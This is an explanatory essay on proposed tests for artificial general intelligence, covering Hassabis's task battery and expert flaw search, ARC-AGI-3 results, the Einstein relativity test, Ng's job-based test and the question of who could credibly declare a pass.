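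In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. Zeng and colleagues give the verified scores for March and July, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for September, and Faisal gives the latest.

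| 2026 | System | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt (2025) already showed one of the games and planned about 120. He said he expected the set to last for years. With the more favourable set-up, it lasted less than six months after launch. The people searching for gaps now seem to need longer to build a new set of puzzles than developers need to solve it.

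Even the best models still make mistakes on the elementary picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can create original ideas. Many people would struggle with that too, so depending on how hard the tasks are, failure might count against a system under Hassabis's definition of AGI but not under Legg's.

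"Easy for people" also needs a definition. The foundation tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, and Kamradt told Scientific American that the average person scored 66%, although any five to ten people would together have all the right answers. A system that scored 66% would match the average person while failing about a third of the puzzles. Under the 18-out-of-20 rule, only the puzzles that nearly everyone solves could count against the system.

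### Would experts judge the system fairly?

Fridman objected that experts would soon take a system's abilities for granted and focus on its remaining faults. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, fits this pattern. It grants that refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős is "a piece of cake" for the newest models, but calls GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous.

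The low score was real, though, and the searchers' job in the second stage is to look for this kind of weakness. A problem arises if their idea of an obvious flaw changes as they get used to the system. They might let a clumsy paragraph pass in the first week, then report a similar one in the seventh as proof that the system can't write.

Fixing the criteria beforehand is a good answer to that. The organiser can say how often the system must fail and how many people must succeed without predicting what the flaws will be. Nie and colleagues worked this way, fixing the rules for checking but letting the workers write almost anything. Human controls need take only a tiny fraction of the time spent searching. If the experts report 100 flaws and 20 people each spend ten minutes on every flaw, the total is about 330 hours.

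But these controls don't deal with the other half of Fridman's objection, that people have obvious defects too, such as his own halting speech. At least 18 out of 20 people might well speak more fluently than he does, so the rule would count his halting speech as a flaw, although nobody doubts that he has general intelligence.

To allow for such individual weaknesses, the experts would have to look for flaws in people too. They could question 20 volunteers for a day each, put every apparent flaw through the same checks, and count the confirmed flaws per person. Neither Hassabis nor Legg has proposed this, but it would take little effort and could change what counts as a reasonable pass mark. If a day's questioning typically exposed one flaw per volunteer, a system with one flaw in 96,000 hours would be far more consistent than any of them, but it would still fail under Legg's rule.

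## Judging the verdict: what a pass or a failure would show

The battery and the expert search both test for things that people can do and a system can't. Neither requires the system to produce anything new, so Hassabis also wants separate evidence of invention.

### Relativity, and a game like Go

In the Einstein test, a system learns only from what people had written before a discovery, and the testers see whether it makes the discovery. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hassabis put the cut-off at 1900 and asked for both special relativity (1905), a theory of space, time and motion, and general relativity (1915), which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He has also used 1901. By February 2026, he was using a cut-off of 1911 and asking only for general relativity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Mentat's *The Einstein test*, a less reliable source,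 describes a version in which the system must come up with special relativity from physics before 1905.

The cut-off date greatly affects the test's difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, the starting point for general relativity. A model with a 1900 cut-off would have to find both ideas itself. Even the few years before 1905 matter, because in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published nearly the same equations that special relativity uses.

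Hassabis's other example was to invent a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go, but he didn't say how to judge the result. Testers could estimate depth by having programs learn the game and counting the levels of skill between a beginner and the best player, where players at each level beat those one level below in, say, two games out of three. Beauty is harder to judge. People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and no panel could tell in two months whether a new game would last. Hassabis thought the systems of 2025 couldn't narrow such a vague request down to something they could work on.

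Hassabis told Fridman that he would want several feats like these, in more than one field, and would then check the system for holes. In February he said of the relativity test alone, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." The version he gave Fridman fits his definition better, because a system that discovered general relativity but couldn't count would still be jagged.

A system could also pass both stages without inventing anything. The battery's tasks have known answers. An expert could ask for a new theory of gravity, but no physicist can produce one on request either, so failing to do so might not count against the system.

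*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason to expect a system to pass both stages but fail at invention. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms and then deduces their consequences. Language models are good at generalising from many examples and increasingly good at deduction. But Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and that nobody can deduce an axiom. The missing step is abduction, proposing a new hypothesis to explain what one sees. Zahavy suggests that models able to simulate the physical world consistently might make abduction possible.

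There is some experimental support for this. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues showed an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different incorrect law for each system, according to 张 (Zhang, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* feature. But the model specialised in orbits, so the result is weak evidence about the general systems of late 2026.

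### Leaks and hindsight in the Einstein test

A current commercial model has already been trained on a great deal of text about relativity. Telling it to behave as if it were 1911 doesn't reliably remove the effect of that training, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. So someone has to train a new model using only text from 1911 or earlier.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford tried to do this with English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and filtered out later material. The model still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

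Modern AI transcription of scanned texts sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids that but makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its transcriptions achieves only 30% of the performance it would reach with human transcriptions and the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to help teach talkie to hold a conversation, which could introduce later ideas too.

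One footnote about curved space could spoil an Einstein test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring how surprising events from 1700 to 2025 are to a model and how well it recalls them. That should reveal training data about the Second World War, but it could easily miss one paragraph of physics. Correctly dated documents may also reflect hindsight. In a forum thread, the writer Gwern asked how many old papers survive and have been scanned because they turned out to be on the right track towards relativity.

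The questions can also reveal too much of the answer. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. Zhang reports that the model mostly failed, but once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons.

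On Zahavy's account, the lift was part of Einstein's jump, so a model that is given it has less to discover. The remark about pulses stands out only to readers who already know about photons. With enough attempts, a model may produce something that resembles the right theory, and then the person who picks the best answer is partly responsible for the result. A stricter test would describe only the observations of the time, let the system ask for any experiment that was then possible, and make it commit to one answer before anyone compared that answer with history.

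A pass under those conditions would be remarkable, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text, so a model that failed might have had too little to learn from. Either result would apply to a training method, because the modern system that people want to know is AGI or not could never take the test itself.

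Invented physics avoids some of these problems, because a modern model can't have read the answer if the testers have just made up the laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the reasoning that led from Kepler to Einstein into four steps and tests models on each separately. This is less demanding than Hassabis's test, because the system doesn't have to work out for itself which steps to take.

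### Objections to the verdict

If a system passes both stages, the experts have shown that flaws are rare, and Legg thinks any gap they couldn't find with reasonable effort doesn't matter in practice. That is a good answer to the question of whether to call the system AGI, but it's less reassuring to someone deciding whether to leave it in charge of a power station, because a serious flaw can stay hidden for years, as KataGo's did.

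A verdict of failure can be wrong too. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found only 12 physics errors by the models, or about 5%. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that scores, some as low as 30%, rose to as high as 94% after the researchers corrected the questions. Experts who can question a system at length should make fewer mistakes than graders of a fixed exam, but the finding is another reason to have an independent panel check every alleged flaw.

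Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people, and that we think we are general only because the problems we can conceive of are the ones we can handle. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain is approximately a Turing machine, meaning that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

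LeCun answered with a calculation that treats the optic nerve as a million wires, each either on or off. That allows 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A visual task assigns a yes or a no to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If 3.2 × 10^15 bits are enough to describe all the connections in a brain, brains can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these tasks, a vanishingly small share.

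The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want to compute. LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. Hassabis's reply also implies more than he needs, because he described AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines too. If that were enough for generality, current models would already be general and there would be nothing to test. The test's two stages measure what a system can do with the time and memory it has. A pass would show that the system's abilities are about as broad as ours, and LeCun could accept that and still refuse to call it general.

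Others complain that the bar is too high. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, declared in January 2026 that AGI was already here. Sloan argued that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, while training language models had produced something far broader. In remarks published by Versolexis, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted an AGI that is "still going to be jagged" but can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Such a system could transform the economy and still fail Hassabis's test.

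Hassabis can agree with all of that, since he has a separate name for the economic milestone. But it limits the test's uses. A government that waited for a system to pass before preparing for AI's effects on jobs could easily be years late.

### Andrew Ng's test of work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which tests job performance directly. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

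Ng thinks this matches what the public means by AGI, and that companies use much weaker definitions to claim AGI is near. Like Legg, Ng distrusts fixed tests, because AI teams end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly, whereas a judge can ask for anything.

A system could pass either test and fail the other. One that runs a call centre well but miscounts the mugs in a photograph could pass Ng's test and fail Legg's. One that matches typical people at everything would qualify as Legg's minimal AGI, but it would fail Ng's test in most professions, as most people would. Ng's test would also quickly expose a system that does well at short tasks but can't learn a job over several days. A battery of five-minute tasks would miss this weakness, and the experts would find it only if some of them spent days on one piece of work.

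Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must do. A system that could do 90% of jobs would have a 90% chance of passing a test on one randomly chosen job, but only a 12% chance of passing on all of 20 (0.9^20). So a single multi-day trial is weak evidence of generality, and a convincing version of Ng's test would also need something like a battery of jobs.

### How the systems of late 2026 would do

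Nobody appears to have run Hassabis's whole test on any system, but there is enough evidence to say how the best current models would probably do.

Current AI models are extraordinarily good at mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That month, however, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index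 in October 2025, so progress has been very fast, but the model still falls short on most of the projects.

Those shortfalls are flaws by Hassabis's standard, because a human professional completed every project, but not by Legg's, because a typical person couldn't do most specialist freelance work. The index is also the nearest thing to results for Ng's test, although it doesn't include that test's days of training and feedback. If a judge picked three of its projects at random and the results were independent, Claude Fable 5.2 would have about a 7% chance of matching the professional on all three.

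The models would fail Legg's test anyway, because of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*. Those mistakes also give a rough idea of how long a simple flaw takes to find. The best models get 2% to 4% of single attempts wrong, so someone asking one such question a minute should see a mistake after 25 to 50 minutes on average. Finding one would take longer without a list of questions that models are known to get wrong, but a team of experts seems very unlikely to need two months.

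Invention is harder to judge. People had already posed the famous problems, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that he wanted systems to come up with their own hypotheses, rather than only prove existing ones. But finding a proof can require new ideas. According to Zhang, Mullainathan called an AI's refutation of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026 real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan also thought the AI mostly combined ideas from the existing literature and didn't make the kind of leap Einstein did. The gap is probably narrower than when Hassabis described it, though no system has done anything like discovering relativity from old texts.

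Hassabis still puts AGI in the future, but his forecasts have moved closer. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* profile for his October 2026 forecast and the one from earlier that year. The May forecast comes from Mentat.

| When Hassabis spoke | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% chance within five years | by 2030 |
| Earlier in 2026 | three to five years | about 2029 to 2031 |
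| May 2026 | around 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The July 2025 figure is a probability and the others are ranges, so they aren't strictly comparable. Press reports also disagree about some of the earlier forecasts. The latest forecast seems to move the middle of the range about a year earlier.

### Who could declare a pass

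OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI has already arrived. In April 2026 he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, 2026). On 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). This was his personal opinion, and he left users to decide whether the model qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

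Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and posted "AGI has arrived" three days later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus too. Marcus helped develop a published definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

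Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He seems to be right, since even the newer GPT-6.2 Astra makes mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*.

Walsh also pointed out that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance, though investors may disagree.

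There is no obvious outside authority to give the verdict. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra and said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Governments haven't taken on the job either. The US government looked at Astra before its release, but The Next Web notes that the arrangement was voluntary and involved no approval. The European Commission's powers to evaluate models apply once the models are on the market.

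Google has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI. When Fridman asked what would happen if DeepMind's own system came up with a new theory of physics, Hassabis said the company would probably have world experts check it before announcing anything. That is sensible for a discovery, since other physicists can test the theory afterwards. A claim that hundreds of experts found no flaw is much harder for outsiders to check, especially if the developer chose the experts and they worked in private. Such a claim would be credible only if someone independent ran the search and published every flaw the experts reported, including the disputed ones.
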